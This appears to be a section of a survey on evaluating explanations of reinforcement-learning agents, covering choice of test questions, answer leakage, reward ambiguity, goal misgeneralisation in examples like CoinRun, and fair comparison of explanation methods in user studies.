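A preference question takes very little effort to set up, because it needs only some sample explanations and a form. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) asked 82 people one in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. The agent in their example crosses a small grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. Participants saw explanations in pairs, some about the next action and some about the whole policy, and picked the one that better helped them understand the agent. They then said which properties had guided their choice. They preferred explanations that dealt with strategy and gave plenty of information.

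This result may favour global explanations only because the grid was so simple. Van der Waa and colleagues note that the best next action was usually obvious. Explaining an obvious move adds nothing, so people might have cared more about single actions in a harder game.

More generally, people can like an explanation and learn nothing from it. Gyevnar and Towers therefore argue for objective questions, which have a right answer. They say that ratings of satisfaction or understanding only record opinions, and may depend on how the question is worded and who answers it. Yet researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without checking that it helps its intended audience do anything. Gyevnar and Towers want them to measure *actionability*, an explanation's ability to change what people do.

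Some studies ask very weak opinion questions. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reviews 128 papers from across explainable AI that involved people. Many simply asked participants whether the method was explainable, yes or no. Others asked them to compare its explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one full of grammatical errors.

Even in a well-designed study, participants' opinions of an explanation can also differ from how well it helps them perform. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) tested *counterfactual explanations*, which show the game altered slightly so that the agent would choose a different action. Participants picked out the objects that mattered most to each of three Pac-Man agents. Those who saw the new explanations scored 1.65 out of 3 on average, against 0.8 for those who saw none. They were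 no more satisfied, though, so a study that asked only about satisfaction would have missed the benefit.

Ratings may still contain some information about performance, even if they can't replace a test of it. In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), the number of correct predictions people made had no significant effect on how predictable they found the system, but in a separate analysis, those ratings did help to predict which answers were correct. Gyevnar and Towers would keep ratings because comparing people's confidence with their accuracy shows whether an explanation makes them confidently wrong, which can be worse than having no explanation.

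### What will the agent do next?

Next-action prediction is the easiest objective question to set up. The researcher only has to run one agent in a selection of states and record its actions. People can answer well if they understand what drives single decisions, so the question favours explanations with a short horizon, such as heat maps and decision trees.

Gyevnar and Towers list several drawbacks of asking participants to predict an agent's action. The question is awkward when there are very many possible actions, such as steering-wheel angles. The answer can be easy to guess. An agent may also take thousands of actions in one episode, so predicting one of them gives little indication of where it is heading.

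Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that people should predict what the model will do, whether or not the model is correct. Guessing is a particular problem when the agent plays well, because participants can work out the best move and ignore the explanation. States in which the agent makes a mistake, or in which several moves look equally sensible, are more informative.

The explanation can also make the task trivial. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) gave participants a simple model of the agent's policy, such as a decision tree, along with some game states, and asked which action the agent would take. Anyone who can follow the tree's branches will arrive at an action. This fairly tests whether the tree is readable, but people can pass without learning anything about the agent that they could use once the tree is gone.

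A better design is to explain one situation and ask about another. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of this kind with 81 people. An agent had to reach a green square on a map where some of the coloured shapes were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. They guessed whether the agent would go up or down. The researchers then chose which shape was dangerous so that this guess was always wrong. Participants then saw the correct answer and, in three of the four groups, an explanation. One type of explanation was that the other route passed close to the dangerous blue obstacles. Finally, participants made predictions on two new maps where the same shape was dangerous.

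| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential (names the danger) | 85.7% |
| Comparison of average Q-values | 66.7% |
| Heat map of expected reward | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

Random guessing would give 25%. The experiential explanations did significantly better than no explanation, but their lead over the other two types was not statistically significant. The groups were small (85.7% is 18 of 21 people, and 55.0% is 11 of 20). People without an explanation also did fairly well, because seeing the correct answer on one map was already a strong hint about the next.

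### What is its goal?

A goal question takes far more preparation, because researchers have to write several reward functions that don't overlap, train an agent on each, and describe every goal in plain words. But it is about what the agent was trained to do, which Towers and colleagues consider a better match for reinforcement learning than a question about single moves. It favours explanations that cover events far ahead or show what the agent gets rewarded for.

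A goal-guessing test also favours explanations that give the goal away. This is *answer leakage*, where the explanation contains the answer to the test question or a cue that reveals it. The bar labels in a reward-decomposition chart can reveal the goal, and so can a SySLLM summary if the prompt described the task. A next-action test has different sources of leakage, since VIPER's tree outputs an action and the agent's choice in a reward-decomposition chart is the action with the highest total.

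Whether an explanation leaks the answer therefore depends on the question. One of the four methods in the goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues was a sentence describing the agent's next action. That sentence would give away the answer if participants had to predict the next action, but it is a legitimate, though meagre, explanation if they have to identify the goal.

Tests must therefore exclude explanations that state the answer, whether participants are asked for the agent's next action or its goal. This rules out some useful methods. For an operator who needs to know which way a robot is about to turn, few explanations are more useful than "it will turn left", but a next-action test cannot include it.

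Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, suggest correcting for leakage instead. They studied written explanations of a language model's outputs, with a second model as the reader. An explanation leaks if the reader can work out the output from the explanation alone, without seeing the input. They then calculate how much the explanations improve the reader's accuracy, separately for the leaking and the non-leaking cases, and average the two gains:

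$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{leaking}} + \Delta_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. On those 80, accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, and on the other 20 it rises from 50% to 55%. The ordinary gain is 41 percentage points. The adjusted gain, which weights the two groups equally, is 27.5 points, but the leaking cases still account for nearly all of it.

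The correction is harder to apply to goals, because a good explanation of an agent's goal should let people name the goal whether or not they can see the game board. By this definition it would leak, just like an explanation that states the goal outright. Hase and colleagues think leakage makes the test result hard to interpret, but they don't regard it as a defect in the explanation.

Renaming things does not fully solve the problem either. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes tests in which language models were the readers and labels such as "Class_1" replaced the real category names. The explanations still revealed which label stood for which category, and even replacing the names with synonyms might not have prevented this. The paper recommends adding a comparison condition that reveals the names and explains nothing else. If a real explanation scores no higher than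 this condition, its score may be due to leakage. A goal study could similarly show one group only the labels from a reward chart, without the values.

### What is its next sub-goal?

Sub-goals lie between the next action and the final goal. Gyevnar and Towers see two advantages in asking about them. First, the answer gives a good deal of information about behaviour over a longer stretch, which is useful for debugging. Second, researchers no longer have to exclude explanations that state the next action or the final goal, because neither is enough to identify the sub-goal. A participant who knows that Pac-Man will step left and that he wins by eating the ghost still can't tell whether he is heading for the pill.

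Participants' answers about a final goal can be checked against the reward function, and their answers about the next action against the policy, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective method for determining an agent's true sub-goal. Suppose HUNT, the ghost-eating agent, runs down a corridor towards a junction with the pill beyond it. Its behaviour is consistent with trying to reach the junction, reach the pill, or keep a safe distance from the ghost.

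Researchers may have to label the states by hand. They could ask several people to label them and keep only the states on which everyone agrees, but those are likely to be the states where the sub-goal is obvious without an explanation. They could also use the strategic states from SSX as the answers, but that would be unfair to every other method, because SSX would supply both an explanation and the answer key.

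### What would change its action?

Researchers can also ask participants to alter the situation so that the agent would take a different action, either any other action or a particular one. Participants might choose from a list of altered states or edit the state on a screen. In the grid world of Gyevnar and Towers, for example, moving the villager three tiles closer to the soldier would change what the soldier does.

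The researcher can easily check an answer by running the policy on the altered state. Checking takes a lot of computation if participants have to find the *smallest* change that works, because the researcher must then search through many alternatives. The question favours decision trees, which people can run through in their heads. A heat map could also help by showing which objects are worth moving. The leakage problem here affects counterfactual explanations, because they typically show the answer.

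### Which agent is better, and what is wrong with it?

The remaining questions involve judging agents. To ask which of two agents is better, researchers must define "better". Huber and colleagues used two definitions: which agent would score more points, and which would survive longer. They found the right answers by having each agent play 50 episodes, and dropped one comparison because the two agents survived for almost the same time. They also cropped the score and the remaining lives out of the images because these would have revealed the answer.

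Asking participants which of two agents performs better suits explanations that cover many states, because one good move is weak evidence of an agent's overall performance. But the question has only two answers, so random guesses are right about half the time, and a participant can choose the right agent after noticing a single blunder by the other.

The same explanations can help people answer one question but not another. Huber and colleagues found that explanations doubled participants' scores for understanding strategies but did not significantly improve their choice of agent. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, compared these explanations with a new kind that shows only altered situations the agent could reach during play. The agents had to shoot a dragon on a small grid. One avoided heavily penalized moves, while the other finished as quickly as possible. Participants studied ten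 explained states for each agent and then predicted its actions in ten others without explanations.

| Question | RACCER (63 people) | GANterfactual-RL (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| What will the agent do? | 76.2% correct | 70.9% correct |
| Which agent is cheaper, and which is faster? | 53.2% correct | 58.6% correct |

Participants who saw RACCER's explanations predicted actions significantly better than the other group. The groups did not differ significantly when choosing an agent, and neither did much better than chance. Someone can learn to expect an agent to chop through a wall but not realise that it does so to save time.

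Asking what is wrong with an agent is closer to what developers do, but it requires an agent with a known fault, which researchers usually have to create. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, used an agent for the game Space Invaders that could not see its own ship. Sixty participants watched this agent and a normal one play a full game each, then said which agent was faulty and what it could not see. They answered again after studying 20 explanations.

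Half of the participants saw counterfactual images generated by a neural network. Before the explanations, 57% of them identified the faulty agent, and afterwards 90% did. None of them named the exact fault at first, but 60% did afterwards. The other half saw the most similar recorded frame in which the agent had acted differently. Their success rate fell from 63% to 47%, although a drop of that size could be chance in a group of 30. Both groups went through the same steps, so extra time and practice are unlikely to account for the first group's improvement. All 60 people said the explanations were useful, including those who did worse after seeing them.

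Participants can detect *that* an agent is faulty by spotting anything odd, but naming the fault requires more specific knowledge and is harder to do by luck. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) made lucky guesses even less likely in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. Their agents made coffee in a game world where the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. To say what had gone wrong, 70 participants chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, which gives 16 combinations. People who saw only the agent's behaviour were right 27% of the time. Those who also saw generated images of what the world should have looked like for the agent to act correctly were right 65% of the time.

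This design somewhat favours the explanation, because a participant could compare the two images and look for the missing object. A person with a malfunctioning coffee robot would want to do the same. However, the agents were unusually fragile, because the researchers deliberately trained them in a world that never changed so that small alterations would make them fail.

### Matching the question to the purpose

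Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people need global explanations to detect bias or gain scientific understanding, and local ones to justify a particular decision. Researchers can choose the test question on the same basis.

| Purpose of the explanation | Question to ask | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Help an operator know when to step in | What will the agent do next, in a new situation? | The best move may be obvious |
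| Check before release what the agent has learned to pursue | What is its overall goal? | Needs several trained agents; labels can leak the goal |
| Follow a plan over the next few moves | What is its next sub-goal? | No agreed right answer |
| Investigate one strange decision | What change would alter its action? | Counterfactual explanations show the answer |
| Choose which agent to use | Which agent does better by a stated measure? | Half of all guesses are correct |
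| Find a fault | What exactly is wrong? | Needs a realistic fault; repairing it would be a stricter test |
| Help a person and an agent work together | How well do they do as a team? | They may do well without an explanation |
| Find out what people will want to use | Which explanation do you prefer? | People may prefer one that doesn't help them |

Even when the question is suitable, participants may answer it correctly without understanding the agent. No single question is fair to every method, so a study that compares a heat map with a video of the agent has good reason to use more than one. Gyevnar and Towers point out that researchers can test goal identification and next-action prediction side by side. Participants would need more time, but a method that failed on one question could still succeed on the other.

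## Building agents whose goals are known

Researchers can score guesses about an agent's goal only if they know the goal, so they usually build agents for the test. The standard method, which Gyevnar and Towers describe, is to train one agent on each of several reward functions in the same environment. The possible answers are short descriptions of these reward functions, and the correct one describes the function used to train the agent in question.

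EAT and HUNT were built this way, and so were the four Ms. Pac-Man agents of Towers and colleagues. Keeping to one environment stops participants from recognising an agent by its surroundings. The goals don't have to be sensible. For the soldier who protects a villager, Gyevnar and Towers suggest "die as soon as possible" as one of the options, so that participants can't rely on common sense about what a good player would want.

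The recipe treats the reward function as the agent's goal. This can fail because the agent's behaviour may fit several of the listed goals equally well, leaving participants no way to identify the right one. The agent may also have learned a different goal from the one its rewards describe, which would make the answer key wrong.

### Different rewards can produce the same behaviour

Guessing an agent's goal from what it does is an informal version of *inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem of working out a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return. There are a great many, and they always include the function that gives zero reward everywhere, because under it all policies have the same expected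 return.

Ng and Russell therefore added rules of thumb for choosing among the candidates. One favours reward functions under which the observed policy beats other policies by a wide margin. Another, described in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, favours rewards that are zero in all but a few states. Participants in a study presumably do something similar when they assume that a game character has a simple goal. That assumption is sensible, but they don't learn it from the character's behaviour.

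Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, had already found a systematic way to change a reward function without changing the optimal policy. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its *potential*, with a potential of zero once the game is over. Then replace R with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 1 whenever HUNT is next to some food and 0 otherwise. Stepping next to food now adds 0.9 to the reward, and stepping away subtracts 1. These changes cancel out over each visit, even though they make the new reward function look as if it were partly about food. If HUNT steps next to food and leaves on the following move, the penalty of 1 comes one step later and counts for only 0.9, which cancels the gain. If it stays longer, each extra step subtracts 0.1, and the discounted total is still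 zero.

The same thing happens for any potential. Along a whole trajectory the extra terms cancel in pairs and leave only the potential of the starting state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The Q-value of every action in state s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, this is the only kind of change that preserves the best actions in every environment.

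The ambiguity is larger in any one environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much different kinds of data reveal about a reward function, and shows that recordings of an optimal policy reveal very little about rewards in places the agent never goes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a similar limit for agents whose training encourages some randomness. If the starting conditions and the rules of the environment are fixed, behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in situations the optimal policy never meets.

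Potential shaping is a minor threat to a goal test, because no one would list "eat the ghost, plus 0.9 for stepping next to food" as a possible answer. Situations the agent never visits are a bigger problem, because two ordinary goals can look identical if they differ only in those situations.

### A corridor with a coin at the end

Two agents, COIN and END, are trained in a hypothetical corridor of five cells. Each starts in the leftmost cell, and the episode ends when it reaches the rightmost cell, which holds a coin. COIN earns 1 for reaching the coin, and END earns 1 for reaching the right end. Both learn to walk right. Their reward functions give the same number at every step, so their Q-values also match. With γ at 0.9, stepping right from the first cell has a Q-value of 0.9³, or about 0.73, for both agents.

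Now show people an explanation of one of the agents, chosen by a coin toss, and ask whether its goal is the coin or the right end. If the explanation comes from the policy alone, it is the same for both agents. Suppose a participant who sees it answers "coin" with probability q. That answer is right whenever the agent is COIN, and the opposite answer is right whenever it is END, so the expected accuracy is

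$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The score does not depend on q, so neither a better explanation nor a cleverer participant can raise it above 50%. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that anything computed from an ambiguous source is at least as ambiguous as the source.

Looking inside the network wouldn't help. COIN and END received identical rewards throughout training, so any differences between their networks come from the random numbers used in training. Q-values usually contain more information than behaviour because, as Skalse and colleagues show, they determine the expected reward for every action in every state. In the corridor, though, those expected rewards are the same for both agents.

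A method that reads the reward function can easily beat 50%. A reward-decomposition chart with a bar labelled "coin" would let every participant answer correctly. But they would learn only what the researcher called the reward, because the researcher could swap COIN for END without changing anything the agent does. A study that compared this chart with a heat map might report 100% against 50% and wrongly conclude that the chart gives a much better understanding of the agent.

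Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that, for agents whose training encourages some randomness, observing behavior under the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Here, the researcher could change the corridor so that the agent starts in the middle and the coin is at the left end. An agent whose goal is the coin should then go left, and one whose goal is the right end should go right.

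### When the agent has learned a different goal

COIN might well go right, because nothing in its training showed that the coin mattered and the right end didn't. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports this behavior in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran competently to the end and generally ignored the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that ran past the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

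In this kind of failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The answer key in a goal study would give this agent's goal as "collect the coin", so a participant who correctly worked out from an accurate explanation that the agent just runs to the right would get no credit.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree as the policy itself, so the tree is completely faithful. In one small grid world, the agent consistently got past some lava to reach a goal in the top right corner. But the tree showed that it had mostly learned to follow the wall and avoid lava, and it got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. Anyone who understood the tree would have had good reason to reject "reach the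 goal" as the answer.

Even two parts of the same agent can suggest different goals. The CoinRun agent had one network output that chose actions and another, the *critic*, that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through, leaving the area where the critic's estimates were highest. An explanation based on the critic would therefore suggest "reach the wall", while one based on the agent's actions would suggest "keep moving right". This conflict can't arise in an agent that simply picks the action with the highest Q-value.

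More varied training helps, but the amount needed differs a lot between tasks. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the intended goal, such as reaching a piece of cheese, usually required the same behaviour as a substitute goal, such as reaching the corner. They varied the share of *distinguishing* levels, in which pursuing the substitute can score poorly on the intended goal. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment with a wider range of coin positions.

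| Study | Task | Variety in training that prevented or greatly reduced the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | CoinRun | Coin in a random place in 2% of levels |
| Shah and colleagues | CoinRun | Coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Cheese usually in the corner | About 10% distinguishing levels |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Cheese usually on a dish | About 1% distinguishing levels |

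Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly in the levels that distinguish the goals, so it gets more practice on them. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, it was then enough for 1% of levels to distinguish the goals. These methods can't select levels that never come up, so somebody still has to make sure that distinguishing levels exist.

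An answer key can also be misleading when the agent plays badly. Suppose a HUNT agent has learned to chase the ghost but keeps running into it before eating the pill. A participant might reasonably conclude that it wants to die. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that inferring reward from behaviour always requires an assumption about how the two are related. Most algorithms assume near-optimal play, and participants probably do too.

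Langosco and colleagues tried to distinguish mathematically between agents that pursue the wrong goal and agents that play badly. They compared how well an agent's path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits an arbitrary rule for moving. In a small grid world, this method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to an agent that reliably went to the wrong cell, and 0.07 to one that had memorised a route and then got lost. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

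### Goals that are too easy to tell apart

Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by choosing very different goals. Towers and colleagues selected theirs partly for "strategic distinctiveness", meaning that each goal should lead to visibly different play. But if the goals are too distinct, participants can identify them without an explanation. For example, if one driving agent tries to reach its destination and another tries to crash, participants could tell which is which from five seconds of video.

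This particularly helps methods that show the agent in action. A film could score nearly 100% even if the researchers had picked its clips at random, while a heat map of a single frame wouldn't benefit in this way. The test would also fail to distinguish a good film from a poor one, because both would score close to the maximum.

The Pac-Man agents in *GANterfactual-RL* seem to have avoided this. People who got no explanation still saw five typical moments for each agent, along with the actions it chose, and their low scores left plenty of room for an explanation to help. Other researchers could check their own agents with a small pilot study in which people watch the agents and guess their goals.

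### Checking the agents before the study

Before recruiting anyone, researchers can also measure how often the policies disagree. For two policies π₁ and π₂, one simple measure is

$$D(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi_1(a\mid s) - \pi_2(a\mid s)\big|\Big]$$

Here d is a collection of states, perhaps half from each agent's games. If both policies are deterministic, D is the share of those states in which they pick different actions.

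A high rate of disagreement can be misleading, because agents may disagree for reasons unrelated to their goals. One EAT agent might reach the food by going up and then left, while another goes left and then up. Training several agents for each goal from different random starting points provides a baseline for how much agents with the same goal disagree. If EAT and HUNT disagree in 30% of states, but two EAT agents disagree in 25%, the goals may account for only a small part of the difference.

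Using several agents per goal also prevents participants from succeeding by recognising one agent's habits. The agents' training should differ only in the reward. *GANterfactual-RL* trained two of its three agents with one learning algorithm for 5 million steps and the third with another for 10 million, so some of the differences in how they played may have come from the algorithm.

The choice of test situations can limit the score as well. Suppose there are two goals, and the agent's behaviour reveals which one it has in a share u of the situations but looks the same for both goals in the rest. With explanations of the behaviour in those situations alone, the highest expected accuracy is

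$$u + \frac{1-u}{2}$$

If u is 20%, nobody can expect to score above 60%. A researcher who didn't know this might blame the explanations for the low scores. A poor choice of situations also puts local explanations at a disadvantage, because an explanation that covers many states might include a revealing moment from elsewhere.

To confirm that each agent has the goal it is assumed to have, researchers have to test it in situations where the candidate goals lead to different behavior. Scoring each agent under every reward function is a sensible start. EAT should eat more food than HUNT does, and HUNT should catch the ghost more often than EAT does. This would reveal an agent that plays badly, but the CoinRun agent would pass on its training levels, where it collected the coin without trouble. Researchers have to move the coin to find out whether the agent is pursuing it.

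In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in small mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects, or 27,600 episodes per agent. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. After giving each object a score based on some of the pairs, Brown and Young could predict which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

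These agents generally relied more on shape than on colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a similar maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It is therefore risky to assume which feature of a goal an agent has learned.

Brown and Young also trained most of their agents on one object and then on another, and the agents often kept their preference for features of the first object. Similarly, if someone saves time by training one Pac-Man agent and then adapting copies of it to different reward functions, the copies may all retain something of the original goal.

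If an agent fails these checks, the researcher can retrain it in more varied levels or drop it. The researcher can also correct the answer key, but that takes more work because the new label needs testing too. For example, Langosco and colleagues needed the passable wall to tell whether the agent had learned to "move right" or "go to the wall".

### Asking about important objects or measurable behaviour

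Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by not asking for a goal. *GANterfactual-RL* asked participants to choose up to two objects that were most important to each agent, from a list of Pac-Man himself, normal pills, power pills, normal ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. One agent had the game's standard rewards, where blue ghosts are worth the most. Another earned points only for power pills, and the third earned 1 point for every step it survived. The right answers were blue ghosts for the first agent, power pills for the second and normal ghosts for the third.

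The third agent shows how this differs from naming a reward. It earned nothing from ghosts but had to avoid them. Participants could score the point without knowing whether its goal was "survive" or "stay away from ghosts", which would be hard to tell apart by watching it play. In a related design, Septon and colleagues told participants that their Pac-Man agents might weight the parts of the reward differently, and then asked about each agent's behaviour.

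The object question is also fairly hard to guess. There are 21 ways to select one or two objects from six, and only two earn the point, the right object alone or the right object with Pac-Man. Random selection would score about 0.3 out of 3. People who saw no explanation scored 0.8, well above that. Those who saw an older kind of counterfactual explanation scored 1.18, and those who saw the new kind scored higher.

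But the scoring seems unfairly strict for the first agent. Ghosts turn blue only after Pac-Man eats a power pill, so "blue ghosts and power pills" is a good description of what matters to an agent that hunts blue ghosts, yet that answer received no credit. The answer key still relied on the reward functions, so if the first agent had never learned to hunt blue ghosts, the question would have had the same problem as "collect the coin".

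Rachum and colleagues propose a definition that doesn't depend on the reward function. In their framework, BXRL (Behavior-Explainable Reinforcement Learning), a behaviour is any function that turns a policy into a number:

$$m : \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

Π is the set of all policies, and a larger m(π) means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For a driving agent, tailgating could be the average probability of not slowing down when the car in front is close:

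$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D_{\text{close}}}\big[\,1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\,\big]$$

D_close is a fixed collection of such situations. If it contains three, and the agent slows down in them with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the agent's tailgating score is 0.6. Researchers could then ask participants which of two agents tailgates more and calculate the right answer from the policies, whether or not either agent had learned its intended goal.

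A behaviour measure can also capture things that a goal leaves out. Rachum and colleagues trained a driving agent with rewards for speed and for keeping right, and a penalty for crashing. It first learned to avoid crashes by driving slowly. Later it sped up and crashed more often, because the reward for extra speed outweighed the penalties. "Drive fast, keep right and don't crash" describes the goal at both stages. To measure the risky driving, they picked six situations in which turning left, turning right or speeding up had led to a crash two steps later, and averaged the agent's probability of making the same mistake.

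The measure's main weakness is that its result depends on which situations it includes. One agent may start to overtake 20 metres behind the next car and another at 10 metres. If the measure includes only situations at 20 metres, the second agent will seem to overtake very rarely. An agent may also act bizarrely in situations that it never reaches in practice, and including those would distort its score. Overtaking also takes several actions in sequence, which a simple average doesn't capture well. Rachum and colleagues suggest remedies for all three problems but haven't tested them. They also haven't yet built an explanation method for behaviours or tried one on people. Even knowing how an agent behaves doesn't show what it is trying to achieve, since two agents may tailgate equally, one to save time and the other because it never learned to brake.

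## Giving each method the same chance

The simplest study shows one group of people a global explanation and another group a local one, then counts how many in each group name the right goal. Suppose the first group watches a HIGHLIGHTS film of five clips, the second studies a saliency map of one moment, and the first group does better. This result wouldn't show that global explanations are better for identifying goals, because the two groups differed in many other ways.

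| | Film group | Heat-map group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | Five clips | One moment |
| Who chose them | An algorithm that looks for important moments | The researcher |
| Viewing time | The length of the film, plus any replays | However long one picture takes |
| Medium | Video | Still image |
| Access to the reward function | None | None, but a reward chart in its place would show parts of it |
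| Instructions | Hardly any | What the colours mean |
| Polish | Perhaps months of adjustments | Perhaps the raw output of a program |

In a user study by Shefin and colleagues, 270 people answered questions about an agent that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Some saw a local explanation, which gave the expected reward and risk at particular steps. Others saw a global one, a graph of the agent's overall strategy, and the rest saw a combination of the two. When the agent was under attack and had no protection, the local group got 48% of the answers right and the global group 60%. But the local group saw the states with the highest estimated risk, while the graph covered the whole policy. The explanations therefore differed in the number of states, in how the researchers chose them, and in format, and any of these differences could account for the result. Shefin and colleagues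 suspect that the format mattered, because the combined explanation was also a graph and its group also scored 60%.

Sometimes the extra difference is a feature of the interface. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants predicted an agent's behaviour under two conditions. In one, they could look back through earlier states and see how much each feature had contributed to a decision, but had no causal model of the decision. In the other, they had the causal model but could not move between states. Every participant worked under both conditions, with different questions in each, so the comparison did not depend on two groups being equally able. But a change in the score could still come from either gaining the causal model or losing the ability to look back.

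### More states give more chances

The number of states shown can make a large difference to how often viewers identify the agent's goal, even if the explanations don't help. Suppose two policies with different goals choose the same action in 80% of states. A viewer knows both goals and sees some states, along with the action the agent took in each. The viewer gives the right answer if the policies choose different actions in at least one of these states, and otherwise guesses and is right half the time.

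With one random state, the expected accuracy is 60%, as in the earlier calculation where behaviour revealed the goal in 20% of situations. With k random states, the viewer has to guess only if all k fail to separate the policies, so the expected accuracy is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.8)^k$$

| Random states shown | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 95% |

A "global" group with five states would beat a "local" group with one by about 24 percentage points, even though neither had received an explanation. This figure is only illustrative, because real viewers overlook things and may not know what an agent with each goal would do. The formula also assumes that the states are independent, but neighbouring moments in a clip are nearly identical, so a clip of 20 states gives far less information than 20 separate ones. Still, a group that sees more of the agent's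 behaviour than the other is likely to have this kind of advantage.

Selecting better states has a similar effect. If half the states an algorithm picks distinguish the two policies, seeing one of its picks gives an expected accuracy of 75%, about the same as seeing three random states. Showing both groups the same number of states is therefore not enough to make the comparison fair.

Testing a local explanation on its own doesn't avoid the problem either, because a local explanation is always about some state, and somebody has to pick that state. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) left out a local-only group for this reason in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*. They point out that researchers studying local explanations usually make a global decision about which states to show, without treating it as part of what they are testing.

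### Equal time is not always fair

Some displays take longer to read than others, so the same time limit can be unfair to some groups. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a laboratory study of 124 people with no background in AI. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack an object in one of four areas of a map. Participants all saw the same 14 decisions, and predicted each one before seeing what the agent did. The control group got no explanation, a second group got saliency maps, a third got reward-decomposition bars, and a fourth got both.

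Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. The group with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At every decision, this group took longer than the time it takes to read the maps plus the time it takes to read the bars, presumably because they also had to work out how the two displays fitted together.

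The group with both displays gave significantly better descriptions of how the agent worked than the control group (p = 0.005). But at three of the 14 decisions, it had the lowest share of correct predictions, and the control group had the highest. Some people with both displays tried to account for everything they had seen, while people in the control group applied a simple rule such as "it attacks the enemy with the lowest health" and were right. So the same explanation can look helpful or harmful depending on the situation and the question, and a tight time limit would make it look worse.

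Without a time limit, a group that spends twice as long may do better through effort alone. A reasonable compromise is to use a pilot study to choose a limit long enough that few people in any group run out of time, and to report the time taken along with the scores. If one method gives 70% accuracy in two minutes and another gives 75% in ten, readers should know the times as well as the accuracies.

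### Medium, instructions and polish

Video suits some explanations better than others. Huber and colleagues laid saliency maps over video, and one participant complained that the green area was hard to see. The maps changed constantly, so they blended each one into the next to reduce flicker. Anderson and colleagues let people study still maps. If saliency maps do badly in video and well in still images, the medium may be the reason.

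Instructions matter most for displays that people have never seen before. In pilot studies, Huber and colleagues found that some participants took widely scattered highlights on a heat map as the sign of a good agent, because it seemed to be considering more information. The scatter actually meant that the agent hadn't yet learned what was important. In the main study, participants who had taken a course in AI or done research on it seemed to benefit more from the maps, but each group had only four or five of them. The general public might have done better with more training, in which case the study partly measured how well a short tutorial teaches people to read heat maps.

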